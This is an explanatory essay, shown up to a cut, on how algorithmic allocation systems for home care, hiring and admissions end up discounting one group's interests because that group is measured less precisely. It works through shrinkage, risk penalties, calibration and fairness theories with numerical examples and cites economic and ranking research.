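# When AI allocation systems discount the same group every time because its interests are uncertain

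## The question and the ideas it rests on

An allocation system is a procedure for deciding who receives a good when there is not enough for everyone who could use it. Such goods include home-care places, school places and donor kidneys, and some public programmes now use software to help make these decisions. One such system ranks claimants by how much each would probably gain, which requires evidence about their interests. An interest is anything that makes a claimant's life go better or worse and so gives a reason to allocate the good to them. The evidence is seldom complete, and gaps in it can lower a claimant's rank. An expected-value discount is a reduction in the weight a system gives an interest because of doubt about whether the interest exists, how strong it is or what it consists of.

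Often such discounts come from case-by-case uncertainty and fall on different people in different decisions. One applicant's medical records are out of date, another has a rare illness, and over many decisions nobody loses out much more often than anybody else. A group discount falls on members of the same group in every decision. The question is whether a discount that would be acceptable in each decision alone becomes unfair when the same group always bears it.

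### An example: ranking applicants for home care

Suppose an agency has fewer home-care places than applicants, and its model ranks the applicants by expected benefit. In each of two groups, A and B, half the applicants have high need and half have low need. A place is worth 10 points of benefit to a person with high need and 2 points to a person with low need. The model estimates need from an intake form, which covers group B's first language badly. Whether a person's need is high or low, the form identifies it correctly nine times in ten for A and seven times in ten for B.

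Expected value is the average of the possible values of an outcome, each weighted by its probability. A ticket with an equal chance of paying 10 or nothing has an expected value of 5, although it never pays 5. For an A applicant whom the form marks as high need, the expected benefit of a place is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2, or 9.2 points. For a B applicant with the same mark, it is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2, or 7.6 points, so the B applicant ranks lower by 1.6 points.

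The uncertainty helps group B applicants who are marked as low need. Their expected benefit is 4.4 points, compared with 2.8 for A applicants with the same mark, because the uncertainty pulls B's estimates closer to the average, which is 6 for both groups. But an agency with few places fills them from the top of the list, where the uncertainty puts B applicants at a disadvantage.

Australia's home-care programme, Support at Home, has some of the same features. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to a Senate committee, reports that 100,191 people were waiting for an ongoing place at the end of March 2026, and that the median time from application to the start of ongoing services was 347 days. Applicants answer standardised questions, and algorithms then set their funding level and priority. But neither algorithm ranks people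 by expected benefit. *Aged care single assessment system*, by the national audit office (ANAO), describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, and the priority categories come from adding up points, such as one for living alone and one for cognitive impairment. Every Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander applicant also gets a point, which helps offset any disadvantage the questions create for them. Australia therefore provides real cases of uneven measurement, but the ranking by expected benefit remains hypothetical.

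### Doubt about existence, strength and content

A system can be unsure whether a group has the relevant interest at all. This doubt is serious for crabs or insects but hardly arises in home care, since nobody seriously questions that older people in group B have an interest in washing safely or in not falling. If relief from an injury would be worth 10 points to a crab that can suffer, and the chance that crabs can suffer is 20%, the expected value of relief is 2 points. This is also a shared uncertainty, meaning that it concerns a single fact that, once known, would resolve the doubt for every member of the group.

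The doubt in the home-care example is about strength. The agency knows that B applicants have needs and roughly what those needs are, but it cannot reliably tell which applicants have large ones. The Inspector-General of Aged Care has received many reports that the Australian tool's standard questions fail to capture the communication styles and preferences of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Specialist assessors from those communities say that they have to rephrase the questions and take more time to reach a correct assessment. These reports come from people who work with the system or are assessed by it, and they give no error rate to compare with the 70% in the example.

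An agency may also know that a person needs a great deal and still not know what would help. Translation errors can cause this. Aged Care Insite (2024) reported on a Western Sydney University study of assessment questionnaires in several languages. In the first Chinese version, a quality-of-life question about "love and pleasure", meant to ask about enjoyment, took on a sexual sense, so even a careful answer would be evidence about the wrong thing. The Inspector-General describes a similar fault in the Australian funding algorithm, which starts with physical function, so a person with dementia who can shower may count as independent despite lacking the judgement to do it safely alone.

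Doubt about content, meaning which help would suit a person, lowers expected value even when the level of need is certain. Suppose a B applicant certainly has high need, but the agency has only an even chance of picking the right service. If the right service is worth 10 points and the wrong one 2, the expected benefit is 6. Asking more precisely how much help the person needs would not change that figure, but asking which help they want might raise it to 10.

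### Accurate and biased discounts

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things turn out true. In the example, the model is calibrated for group B if, among a hundred B applicants to whom it assigns a 70% chance of high need, about seventy have high need. A model can be calibrated overall without being calibrated for each group. If the two groups were equally large and the model assigned an 80% chance to everyone marked as high need, its probabilities would be right for all applicants taken together, but too low for A and too high for B.

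A discount is accurate when it follows from calibrated probabilities within each group. The 1.6-point gap between the two applicants marked as high need is accurate in this sense. Now suppose that the model treats the form as correct only 55% of the time for group B, when the true rate is 70%. The expected benefit for a B applicant marked as high need drops to 6.4 points, and the gap with group A grows to 2.8 points. Of those 2.8 points, 1.2 are bias, a mistake about B that the agency should correct on any view of fairness.

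Economists draw nearly the same line. They define statistical discrimination as treating individuals differently because group membership helps to predict something that cannot be observed directly, such as how productive a job applicant would be. Some call it "efficient discrimination", on the assumption that the beliefs behind it are correct. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (2019), Bohren, Haggag and colleagues examined how often researchers check that assumption by reviewing empirical work on discrimination in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018. About 62% of the papers distinguished prejudice from statistical motives, but only 10.5% distinguished accurate from inaccurate beliefs, and 6.7% built that distinction into their analysis. The omission matters because an employer who dislikes a group and an employer who wrongly thinks its members less productive may offer them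 exactly the same low wage. Telling the two apart takes further data, for instance on what the employers believe and how the workers perform.

Nobody has such data yet for the Australian tool. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the national government, published an investigation of it in October 2026 and found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. However, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the investigation did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or how often they were wrong. Open Forum's commentary *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* notes that the tool combines eleven separate instruments, each with its own error rate, and that no studies show how well the combined assessment predicts the services people go on to use. If the tool does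 rate some group lower than it should, nobody can currently tell how much of the shortfall is bias.

In the hard question, we set bias aside and assume that the system's probabilities are accurate, but this only means accurate given the information the agency has. A model that has no information about individual members of group B, and assigns each of them the group's 50% chance of high need, would also be calibrated. How much the agency learns depends partly on its own choices. Western Sydney University's *Research calls for translation of aged care assessment tools for CALD community* describes formal translations of assessment forms into Korean, Turkish and Mandarin. Staff reported that clients could interpret the questions for themselves and completed more of the questionnaires. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because completed forms can still contain errors, but it does show that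 an agency can change the quality of measurement for a language group.

### Claims, chances and outcomes

Expected benefit measures how much good a place would do, but fairness may require something else. In the philosopher John Broome's account, a claim is a reason of fairness for a person to receive a good, based on a duty owed to that person in particular. Claims can differ in strength, and fairness requires satisfying them in proportion to their strength. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, give the example of Anna, who worked one day a week on a joint project, and Beta, who worked three. The project is worth 20, so Anna's fair share is 5 and Beta's is 15. The requirement is purely comparative, so on Broome's view people with equal claims who all receive nothing have been treated perfectly fairly. *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that any complaint about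 the waste has to rest on grounds other than fairness.

Wintein and Heilmann and several other philosophers want to add an absolute side to fairness, so that leaving a debt unpaid wrongs the creditor regardless of how other creditors are treated. On either version, fairness can conflict with maximizing total benefit. Broome (1994), in *Fairness versus doing the most good*, examined that conflict in medical care, using Oregon's rationing plan and its treatment of disabilities as the example. The difficulty for the home-care agency is deciding what determines the strength of a claim. If it is a person's actual need, two high-need applicants, one from A and one from B, have equal claims, and the form has merely hidden one of them. But the B applicant's claim is weaker if its strength depends on the need that the evidence supports.

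Ex ante fairness judges an allocation by people's chances before anyone knows the outcome. The philosopher Stefánsson describes one kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. A common view is that a 50–50 lottery should decide, because it gives each patient the same chance. The home-care ranking uses no lottery, and the groups have different prospects from the start. Before filling in the form, a high-need applicant from group A has a 90% chance of an estimate of 9.2 points, while a high-need applicant from group B has no chance of an estimate above 7.6.

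Ex post fairness depends on who ends up with what. The legal scholars Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, compare two policies for Janet and John, who start out equally well off. The first policy gives 900 units of well-being to one of them, with even odds as to which. The second gives each of them 400. Judged ex ante, the first policy is equal, since it gives each an expected gain of 450, and it produces more in total. Judged ex post, it is certain to leave one of them 900 units ahead of the other, and someone who cares enough about equality may prefer the second policy even though it yields only 800. Both judgements are made when the policy is chosen, but the ex post one evaluates each possible result before combining them. Some of the experimental subjects in *When Fair Isn’t Fair* switched standards, first equalising chances and then equalising outcomes.

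### Two opposing intuitions

Suppose the agency makes a hundred choices, each between an A applicant and a B applicant whom the form has marked as high need. Choosing A adds 1.6 points of expected benefit each time, or 160 points over the series. One intuition is that nothing more needs justifying. If the first choice was right, so was the second, and the hundredth A applicant does not gain less from a place because ninety-nine others came before. An official who wanted to depart from the ranking would have to say at which decision, and accept a smaller expected benefit there. Eyal's *Against Fair Chances* gives this view some philosophical support. It asks whether an economic gap is more unfair when it has a "social gradient", for instance when a racial minority is overrepresented among the poor, and argues against Broome and others who hold that a distribution of risks can itself be fair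 or unfair.

The opposing intuition is that a burden that always falls on the same people needs a justification beyond the one for each decision. The Big Questions' blog post *What's Fair is Fair* (2015) illustrates this with the allocation of school places. Half the students are white and half are black, and the good school has room for half of them. One method divides the students into two groups and tosses a coin to choose which group goes there. Another tosses a coin to choose between the races. A third sends all the white students. All three methods fill the same number of places, and both coin tosses give every student an even chance, yet many people will feel uneasy about the toss between races and find the third method plainly unjust.

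Like the third method, the home-care ranking is regular, but the agency has a reason for its order. Of every ten A applicants marked as high need, one really has low need, and that person also ranks above every B applicant. Someone moved by the second intuition can accept that the agency made no error and still object that 1.6 points may justify passing over a B applicant once without justifying it every time.

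Whether group B always bears the burden also depends on which decisions one counts as part of the series, and this matters to both sides. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) models a decision-maker who screens applicants from two groups, one of which has a less informative way of showing its quality. That group has a lower approval rate at screening. But if the decision-maker has only one application slot to offer before screening, she prefers to give it to that group, because its members behave less strategically.

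## How a system arrives at a lower value for one group

A system can discount a group's interests by multiplying their value by a probability, by pulling each member's score toward the group average, or by subtracting a penalty for risk. The calculation determines which members lose and whether any gain.

### Multiplying by the chance that the interest exists

Suppose the home-care agency also offers companionship visits, which are worth 10 points to a person who wants company. Most members of one religious community live with relatives, and the agency is unsure whether they have any interest in visits from strangers, putting the probability at 60%. The expected value of visits for a member is then 0.6 × 10, or 6 points.

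The agency applies the 60% to every member of the community, so a person who would gain 10 points counts for 6, and a person who would gain 5 counts for 3. Everyone loses the same share, so the people with the strongest interest lose the most points. A member can avoid the discount only with evidence that bears on the doubt itself. A request for visits, for example, is a good reason to raise the 60%, but only if the system can record it. Doubt about whether an animal can suffer enters a calculation in the same way, but an animal cannot make a request that would reduce the doubt.

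### Pulling a noisy score toward the group average

Economists worked out another form of discount while studying wages. Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, considered an employer who cannot observe applicants' skill but knows their test scores and group. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated the model more simply. In their version, a test score is true skill plus an error. The error averages zero and is unrelated to skill, and both are normally distributed.

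An employer in this position should not take a high score at face value. If average skill is 5 and an applicant scores 7, the applicant may have a skill of 6 and have been lucky, or a skill of 8 and have been unlucky. People with a skill of 6 are more common than people with a skill of 8, so good luck is more likely, and the best estimate is below 7. How far below depends on the test's reliability, r, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill:

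r = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u))

Var(q) is the variance of true skill, a measure of how widely skill differs between people, and Var(u) is the variance of the errors.

With normal distributions, the best estimate rises in a straight line with the score. The slope of the line is the covariance of skill and score, which measures how closely they move together, divided by the variance of the score. Because the score is skill plus unrelated error, the covariance is simply Var(q), so the slope is r. The line also passes through the group average, since the best estimate for a person with an average score is average skill. The estimate is therefore the group mean plus r times the distance from the mean to the score, which can be rearranged as:

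estimate = (1 − r) × group mean + r × score

Statisticians call this shrinkage. Suppose groups A and B both have an average skill of 5, and the test's reliability is 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. An A applicant who scores 7 gets an estimate of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 7, or 6.6, while a B applicant with the same score gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7, or 5.8. At a score of 3 the order reverses, and the A applicant gets 3.4 while the B applicant gets 4.2. The home-care form likewise moved A's estimates 20% of the way toward the average benefit and moved B's 60% of the way.

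Shrinkage leaves the average estimate in each group unchanged at 5 (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 for A and 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 for B). If employers pay workers their expected productivity, the two groups earn the same on average.

This result requires equal group means. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010), a survey of the field, also describes a case where the test is equally reliable for both groups but one group has lower average skill. If the means are 5 and 4 and the reliability is 0.8, members of the lower group get 0.2 less than members of the other group with the same score, because the formula moves each person's estimate toward their group's average. Aigner and Cain do not count this as discrimination by the employer, though they suspect that the lower average often comes from earlier discrimination, such as in schooling.

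Unlike a constant bias, noise in test scores cannot be removed by adjusting every score in a group by the same amount. Aigner and Cain point out that if a test scored every member of one group a point too low, an employer who knew this could add the point back. Which group has the noisier scores is an empirical question. Phelps assumed that test scores were more reliable for Black workers than for white workers, but Aigner and Cain found this implausible and cited research in which the SAT, the American college entrance test, predicted college grades less well for Black students than for white students.

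### Whether equal averages rule out discrimination

Aigner and Cain define group discrimination as a group's average wage being out of proportion to its average productivity. By that definition, differences in test reliability alone do not produce it, because employers pay every worker an unbiased estimate of what the worker will produce, and each group's average pay matches its average productivity. A rule requiring equal pay for equal scores would not help the less reliably measured group overall, because its low scorers would lose what its high scorers gained. Aigner and Cain add that imperfect tests inevitably lead to pay differences between equally able members of the same group, and that these differences have nothing to do with race or sex.

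However, workers with the same true skill can expect different pay depending on their group. In Aigner and Cain's equations, a worker's average pay is (1 − r) × group mean + r × true skill. For a worker whose true skill is 7, that is 6.6 in group A and 5.8 in group B. The B worker can expect to earn 0.8 less than an equally skilled A worker, and the only cause is the group's noisier test. The group averages still match because B workers with a skill of 3 can expect 0.8 more than equally skilled A workers. Aigner and Cain acknowledge that equally able Black and white workers may receive different pay even when there is no group discrimination as they define it.

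If the test gave employers no information about B workers, r would be zero and every B worker would earn 5, whatever their ability. Able A workers would still earn more than 5, but there would be no group discrimination under this definition, because it considers only whether the group as a whole is underpaid. A skilled B worker would still be underpaid, and another B worker's gain would not make up for that. If claims belong to individuals, as they do in Broome's account of fairness, equal group averages cannot satisfy them. In home care, the offsetting gains also go to the wrong people, B applicants with less need, who may still rank too low to get a scarce place.

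The equal averages also depend on skills staying fixed. Fang and Moro describe an extension by Lundberg and Startz in which workers decide how much to invest in skills before they apply. When a test is noisy, extra skill adds less to a worker's expected pay, and in this model the best level of investment is proportional to r. Group B would therefore invest half as much as group A (0.4 against 0.8). The groups would then differ in average productivity as well as pay, even though they started with the same distribution of ability.

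### Subtracting a penalty for risk

Aigner and Cain then changed one assumption about the employer. Until now, an employer who hired a worker with an estimated skill of 5 did not care how uncertain the estimate was. A risk-averse employer does care, because a disappointing worker costs more than an unexpectedly good one brings in. Aigner and Cain represent this attitude with an exponential utility function:

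U(q) = a − b × e^(−cq)

The constant c measures the strength of the aversion. With c = 1, if a worker is equally likely to have skill 4 or skill 6, an employer would value that worker at about 4.57, although the average is 5.

The employer wants the average of e^(−cq) to be as small as possible. For a normally distributed skill with mean m and variance v, that average equals e^(−cm + c²v/2), so the employer should choose the worker with the highest m − (c/2)v. Here m is the estimate from the shrinkage formula, and v is the uncertainty that remains once the employer has seen the score, which equals Var(q) × (1 − r). The penalty is therefore:

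(c/2) × Var(q) × (1 − r)

With Var(q) = 1, this is 0.1c for group A and 0.3c for group B. The table shows both calculations for each group, with c = 1.

| Test score | A: estimate | B: estimate | A: after penalty | B: after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

A worker with an average score now earns 4.7 in group B and 4.9 in group A. Average pay is also 0.2 lower in group B, so Aigner and Cain do count this as discrimination. B workers who score below 4.5 still earn more than A workers with the same score, but Aigner and Cain knew of no real data showing this pattern.

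They also doubted that the penalty could be large enough to explain gaps of perhaps 10% to 30% between Black and white workers with the same schooling. A big firm hires many people, so workers who turn out better than expected tend to offset those who turn out worse. The employers who minded risk least would bid up the wages of the discounted group. A large penalty would also create demand for better tests, much as employers already used tests in foreign workers' native languages.

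The argument that surprises cancel out also applies to an agency that fills thousands of places, so the agency has much less reason to penalise each uncertain applicant. The other two arguments depend on competition. No rival agency will offer places to the applicants it undervalues, or take its business if it keeps using a poor application form. A public agency could therefore maintain a risk penalty that a competitive market would gradually reduce. But if the agency most wanted to avoid leaving someone in severe need without help, uncertainty would be a reason to raise an applicant's priority.

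### Algorithms that plan for bad cases

Some allocation algorithms include a risk penalty by design. Lobo, Payan and colleagues, in *Fair and Welfare-Efficient Constrained Multi-matchings under Uncertainty*, developed methods for assigning scarce resources when a machine-learning model can only estimate how much each recipient will benefit. Their main example is matching reviewers to conference papers, but they list services for homeless people among the possible uses. One of their methods ignores the average case and maximises the average total benefit across, say, the worst 30% of cases. They show that when the benefits are normally distributed, this amounts to maximising:

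expected total benefit − k × standard deviation of total benefit

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and k increases as the cases get worse, from about 1.16 for the worst 30% to about 2.67 for the worst 1%.

Suppose an agency has one place to fill. It expects an A applicant to gain 5.8 points and a B applicant to gain 6.0. As in the wage example, the remaining uncertainty has a variance of 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. If the agency maximised expected benefit, it would choose the B applicant. If it instead planned for the worst 30% of cases, it would value the A applicant at 5.28 and the B applicant at 5.10, and would choose A.

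The penalty depends on the uncertainty of the whole allocation, so its effect on any one applicant changes with the number of places. With one place, choosing B over A raises the penalty by 0.38 points. If the agency has instead given 100 places to A applicants, and its errors about each applicant are independent, replacing one of them with a B applicant raises the penalty by only about 0.05 points. B's advantage of 0.2 is then enough for B to get the place. But if errors are shared across a group, such as when one mistranslated question distorts every B applicant's estimate in the same direction, they do not cancel, and the penalty for each B applicant can stay close to its full size however many places there are.

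Lobo and colleagues tested their methods on reviewers' bids for papers at three conferences. In one test on the 2015 data, planning for the worst 1% of cases barely changed the results, because the predictions contained little noise. The difference grew when they added noise. A stricter method, which optimises for the least favourable plausible set of benefits, reduced the expected benefit by about 8% in the 2015 test.

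### Wage offers in the laboratory

It is hard to learn from real labour markets whether people penalise risk in this way, because groups there differ in many respects at once. For *Statistical Discrimination in Labor Markets*, Dickinson and Oaxaca therefore set up a market in the laboratory. In each of seven sessions, five people played employers and ten played workers, and they bargained over wages. The workers did no actual work, and the experimenters assigned each worker's output after the deal. Output averaged 3 units in every treatment, and each unit sold for $1. In one treatment, every worker produced exactly 3 units. In another, each worker produced 2 or 4 units with equal probability, and in two others output ranged from 1 to 5 units.

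Across 560 observations from 35 employers, the variance of output had almost no effect on wages. Employers paid less when a worker was more likely to produce less than the average. A 50% chance of this reduced the wage by about 12.5 cents, or 19% of a typical wage of 65 cents. This looks more like loss aversion than the penalty in Aigner and Cain's formula, which depends on variance. The effect came from the male employers, and there were only 15 of them. Dickinson and Oaxaca say they had not considered the chance of a below-average result when they designed the experiment, so this finding needed a further test.

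*Wages, Employment, and Statistical Discrimination* (2012) reports a later experiment with 25 new employers and 400 wage contracts. This time, workers from two groups competed in the same market and wore badges identifying their group. The clearest comparison was between two groups with the same range of output and the same 40% chance of a below-average result, but variances of 2 and 3.2. The group with the higher variance earned about 23 cents less, when both groups' wages averaged a little over a dollar. The chance of a below-average result, which had mattered in the first experiment, no longer had a clear effect.

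Dickinson and Oaxaca also found that workers with a higher variance were about 6 percentage points more likely to be hired in two of three comparisons, and they suggest that employers hired riskier workers in order to pay them less. The evidence for this is weaker, because in both comparisons the two groups had never competed in the same market. The pair that did compete directly had similar chances of being hired. The experiments suggest that some people do pay less for uncertain workers with the same average output, but their results differ on which kind of risk matters. Home care also differs from hiring in that a worker can make up for uncertainty by accepting a lower wage, while an applicant for a care place has nothing to offer, so a risk penalty can only affect who gets the place.

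### The 2026 résumé audit

Field experiments with invented job applicants cover many more employers. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent four applications to each of 9,220 job advertisements from 4,969 US firms, 36,880 applications in all. All the applicants were new college graduates. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant's qualifications and a name that signalled race and gender, so any systematic difference in callbacks between the groups came from the employers' response to the names.

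Employers called back about 15% of applicants. The rate for Black men was 2.1 percentage points lower than for white men, and for Black women it was 1.4 points lower. In management jobs, the rate for Black men was 5.1 points lower, a 28% reduction, compared with 1.7 points lower in office and administrative support. Hispanic women had no significant gap in the main results.

Braun and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which employers combine objective evidence, such as a certificate, with a subjective impression of the résumé. The objective evidence is equally precise for everyone, but the model assumes that impressions of minority applicants are noisier. Management jobs depend more on impressions, so the noise does more harm there. Unlike the shrinkage model, this one assumes that the job's demands determine how much weight employers give to impressions, and that employers do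 not reduce that weight when impressions are less reliable. Braun and colleagues accept that their prediction would weaken or even reverse if employers adjusted for the noise, as in Phelps's model.

The best evidence for their account comes from two credentials: an internship involving sales and client contact, and a combination of programming and data-analysis skills. In jobs with more structured screening, the credentials narrowed the gap between white men and all other applicants by 4.1 and 3.7 points. That gap was only about 2 points to begin with, so the estimates, though imprecise, imply that the credentials closed it. In jobs that relied more on judgement, the credentials gave the other groups no extra advantage over white men. Because the credentials were randomly assigned, their effect within each kind of job is causal. The contrast between the two kinds of job is less certain, because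 the jobs also differ in other ways.

The audit clearly shows unequal treatment, and shows that solid evidence about an applicant can reduce it in some jobs, but it did not measure how noisy employers' impressions were. Prejudice could produce the same pattern if structured screening limits its effect, and Braun and colleagues do not try to separate prejudice from a lack of information. The applications also date from 2016 and 2017, before much of the spread of automated résumé screening. Lang and Lehmann's review of the competing theories, *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, gives a more general reason for caution, because it found that none could explain both the wage gap and the employment gap between Black and white workers.

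### Accurate and mistaken beliefs

In the calculations so far, the employer knew the true average skill of each group and the true reliability of the test. Now suppose group B's average is 5 but the employer believes it is 4.5. Every B applicant's estimate falls by (1 − r) × 0.5, which is 0.3 points at B's reliability of 0.4. If the test were as reliable for B as it is for A, the same mistake would lower the estimate by only 0.1 points. A false belief about a group's average therefore does more harm when the evidence about individuals is weaker.

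A mistake about reliability affects high and low scorers in opposite ways. If the employer thinks B's reliability is 0.2 when it is really 0.4, a B applicant who scores 7 gets an estimate of 5.4 instead of 5.8, and one who scores 3 gets 4.6 instead of 4.2. The group's average does not change, so a check on average pay would miss the error.

Dislike, mistaken beliefs, accurate beliefs and risk aversion can all lead to the same low wage. Suppose B workers receive 0.3 points less at every score than the shrinkage formula gives for a group with an average of 5. The employer may believe, rightly or wrongly, that B's average is 4.5. The employer may instead be risk-averse, with c = 1, or may dislike group B and take off 0.3 points for that reason. All four explanations predict the same offers. A more reliable test would help to identify dislike, because at a reliability of 0.8 that penalty would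 stay at 0.3 points while the other three fell to 0.1. Telling those three apart takes evidence about the workers' output and the employer's beliefs.

Bohren and colleagues proposed two ways to tell whether discrimination comes from inaccurate beliefs or from dislike of a group. Researchers can ask evaluators about their beliefs or vary the information evaluators receive. When Bohren and colleagues gave evaluators accurate information, discrimination based on inaccurate beliefs decreased. Evaluators who simply disliked the group would have no reason to change their decisions in response to that information.

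Aigner and Cain thought mistaken beliefs were unlikely to explain lasting wage gaps, because employers who undervalued good workers would lose business to those who judged them correctly. They conceded that this argument would fail if all current and potential employers made the same mistake. It also fails for a single public agency, which has no competitors. Such an agency rarely learns how the people it turned away would have done with a place, so a false belief about a group can go uncorrected and may even seem to be confirmed.

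Mistaken beliefs about a group can also affect how better measurement changes its average pay. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2026), in *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination*, consider a population in which some workers produce 1 and the others produce 0. If employers can learn nothing about individuals, they pay everyone the share of workers they believe are productive. If they can identify the productive workers perfectly, average pay equals the true share. Suppose the true share is 50%. Moving from no information to perfect information raises average pay from 0.3 to 0.5 if employers believed the share was 30%, but lowers it from 0.7 to 0.5 if they believed it was 70%.

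Escudé and colleagues show that better information also helps employers match workers to suitable tasks. This effect never reduces average pay, but it can be too small to make up for what a group loses when employers stop overestimating it. They also find that giving employers more information about each of two equally skilled populations can widen the pay gap between them. For the home-care agency, a better form for group B would raise the average estimate of the group's needs if the agency had been underestimating them, and could lower it if the agency had been overestimating them.

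## How scarcity turns a small discount into exclusion

A group whose interests are discounted by 5% can lose about 5% of a good or all of it. The loss depends on the rule that turns the system's values into allocations and on how many places there are.

### One place or a hundred hours

Suppose two home-care applicants, one from group A and one from group B, would each gain 10 points of benefit from a place. The agency gives the A applicant's interest a weight of 1 and the B applicant's a weight of 0.95, so their weighted benefits are 10 and 9.5. If there is only one place and the agency maximises weighted benefit, the A applicant gets it, as happens with every similar pair. A weight of 0.5 or 0.999 for the B applicant would give the same result, because the A applicant would still rank first.

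An applicant from group B with a stronger interest can still win. At a weight of 0.95, a B applicant who would gain more than about 10.5 points outranks an A applicant who would gain 10. The discount therefore changes the result only when two applicants' claims are equal or close to it.

Now suppose the agency has 100 hours of care to divide between the two applicants, and each extra hour helps a person less than the one before. A common way to represent this is to measure benefit by the logarithm of the hours. If the A applicant gets x hours, the agency maximises:

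ln(x) + 0.95 × ln(100 − x)

If the A applicant has x of the 100 hours, moving a few minutes from B to A adds benefit at a rate of 1/x and loses it at a rate of 0.95/(100 − x). The total is highest where the two rates are equal, at x = 100/1.95, which gives the A applicant about 51 hours and the B applicant about 49. Here the split depends on the size of the discount, and a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.95 would leave the B applicant with a third of the hours.

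The B applicant gets a share because A's later hours are worth less than B's first ones. If every hour were worth the same however many a person already had, each would count for 1 if given to A and 0.95 if given to B, and the agency would give all 100 to A even though the hours can be divided.

Ranked lists fall in between, because only one person can hold each position but several positions get some attention. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) describes a hypothetical website that ranks six software engineers for employers. Each engineer's relevance score is the share of employers who would find that person relevant. The three men score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women score 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts the men in the top three positions.

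Search researchers usually assume that attention to position j is proportional to 1/log(1 + j). If the top position counts as 1, the men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39. The women therefore get about 45% less exposure, although their average relevance is only 0.03 lower. Singh and Joachims describe the gap as 30% less exposure, which roughly matches the absolute difference of 0.32.

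Sorting by relevance is still the best policy for the employers. The usefulness of a list is the sum of each person's relevance multiplied by the attention their position gets. When attention falls with rank, moving a more relevant person above a less relevant one by swapping their places raises that sum, however small the difference in their relevance. The same reasoning applies to a waiting list on which the first thousand people get a care place and everyone else gets nothing.

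### Selection rates in the home-care example

The two-category intake form from the first example excludes group B completely when places are scarce. It marks half of each group as high need, and every marked A applicant ranks above every marked B applicant. If the groups are the same size, marked A applicants are a quarter of all applicants, so an agency with places for a quarter of applicants or fewer gives every place to group A.

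Some B applicants get places when the form gives finer scores. Suppose need follows the same normal distribution in both groups, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the form's reliability is 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. The agency has places for 10% of applicants and ranks everyone by expected need, which it estimates by shrinking each score toward the average.

Estimates of need vary less for B than for A. True need has a variance of 1 and accounts for a share r of the variance in scores, so the scores have a variance of 1/r. Shrinkage multiplies each score by r, so the estimates have a variance of r² × 1/r = r. Their standard deviation is √r, which is √0.8, or 0.894, for A and √0.4, or 0.632, for B.

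The agency then applies one cutoff to both groups. The cutoff that leaves 10% of all applicants above it is about 0.974, which is 1.09 standard deviations above the mean of A's estimates and 1.54 above the mean of B's. With normally distributed estimates, 13.8% of applicants in A and 6.2% in B are above the cutoff. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of places.

| Places, as a share of applicants | A applicants selected | B applicants selected | B's share of places |
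|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.2% | 93.8% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 13.8% | 6.2% | 31% |
| 1% | 1.84% | 0.16% | 8% |

The form and the applicants are the same in every row. Measured in each group's own standard deviations, the cutoff is always about 1.41 times as far from the mean for B as for A. This makes little difference near the middle of a normal distribution, but farther out the curve falls quickly. Moving the cutoff from 1.09 standard deviations (group A) to 1.54 (group B) reduces the share of people beyond it by a little more than half. At the 1% level, the distances are 2.09 and 2.95, and the reduction is more than nine-tenths. When places are plentiful the effect reverses, because the agency is then identifying the people who need help least, and it can do so more confidently in group A.

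Group B can be selected less often even when its average need is greater. If B's mean were 0.3 higher than A's, the agency would select both groups at the same rate when it had places for about 12.6% of applicants. With places for only 1%, it would select about 1.5% of A and 0.5% of B.

In *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, Garg, Li and Monachou (2020) prove the general result for a school that admits fewer than half its applicants. The school knows that skill has the same distribution in two groups, and it corrects every application for noise and for any average bias. The group with less informative applications still gets less than its share of places. The shortfall grows if only the other group's applications become more informative. In the home-care example, raising the form's reliability to 0.95 for A alone would reduce B's selection rate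 from 6.2% to 5.3%.

The losses fall mainly on the people with the strongest claims. When there are places for 10% of applicants, an A applicant with a true need of 2, higher than about 98% of people's, has a 94% chance of a place, while a B applicant with the same need has a 36% chance. Garg and colleagues show that the gap eventually closes as need rises, because the highest scores stay above the cutoff even after shrinkage. At a need of 4, the B applicant's chance is about 90%, but only about one person in 30,000 has a need that high.

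The paper also shows that students admitted from the less precisely measured group have lower average skill than the other admitted students. The same happens in home care, where the selected B applicants have an average need of about 1.25 and the selected A applicants about 1.43. An auditor who compared only these averages might conclude that the agency favoured group B, when it applied the same cutoff to everyone and missed many B applicants with high need.

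### Applicants whom nobody reviews

Some systems use a ranking only to decide whose application a person will read. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2024) describes a college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants. A model estimates the probability that staff would find each applicant qualified, and the staff read applications from the highest probability down until the class is full.

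The majority group has 10,000 applicants. The model gives 1,000 of them a 0.9 probability of being qualified and the other 9,000 a probability of 0.01, so about 990 of the 10,000, or 9.9%, should be qualified. The model has much less information about the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each a probability of 0.1, so about 200 of them, or 10%, should be qualified.

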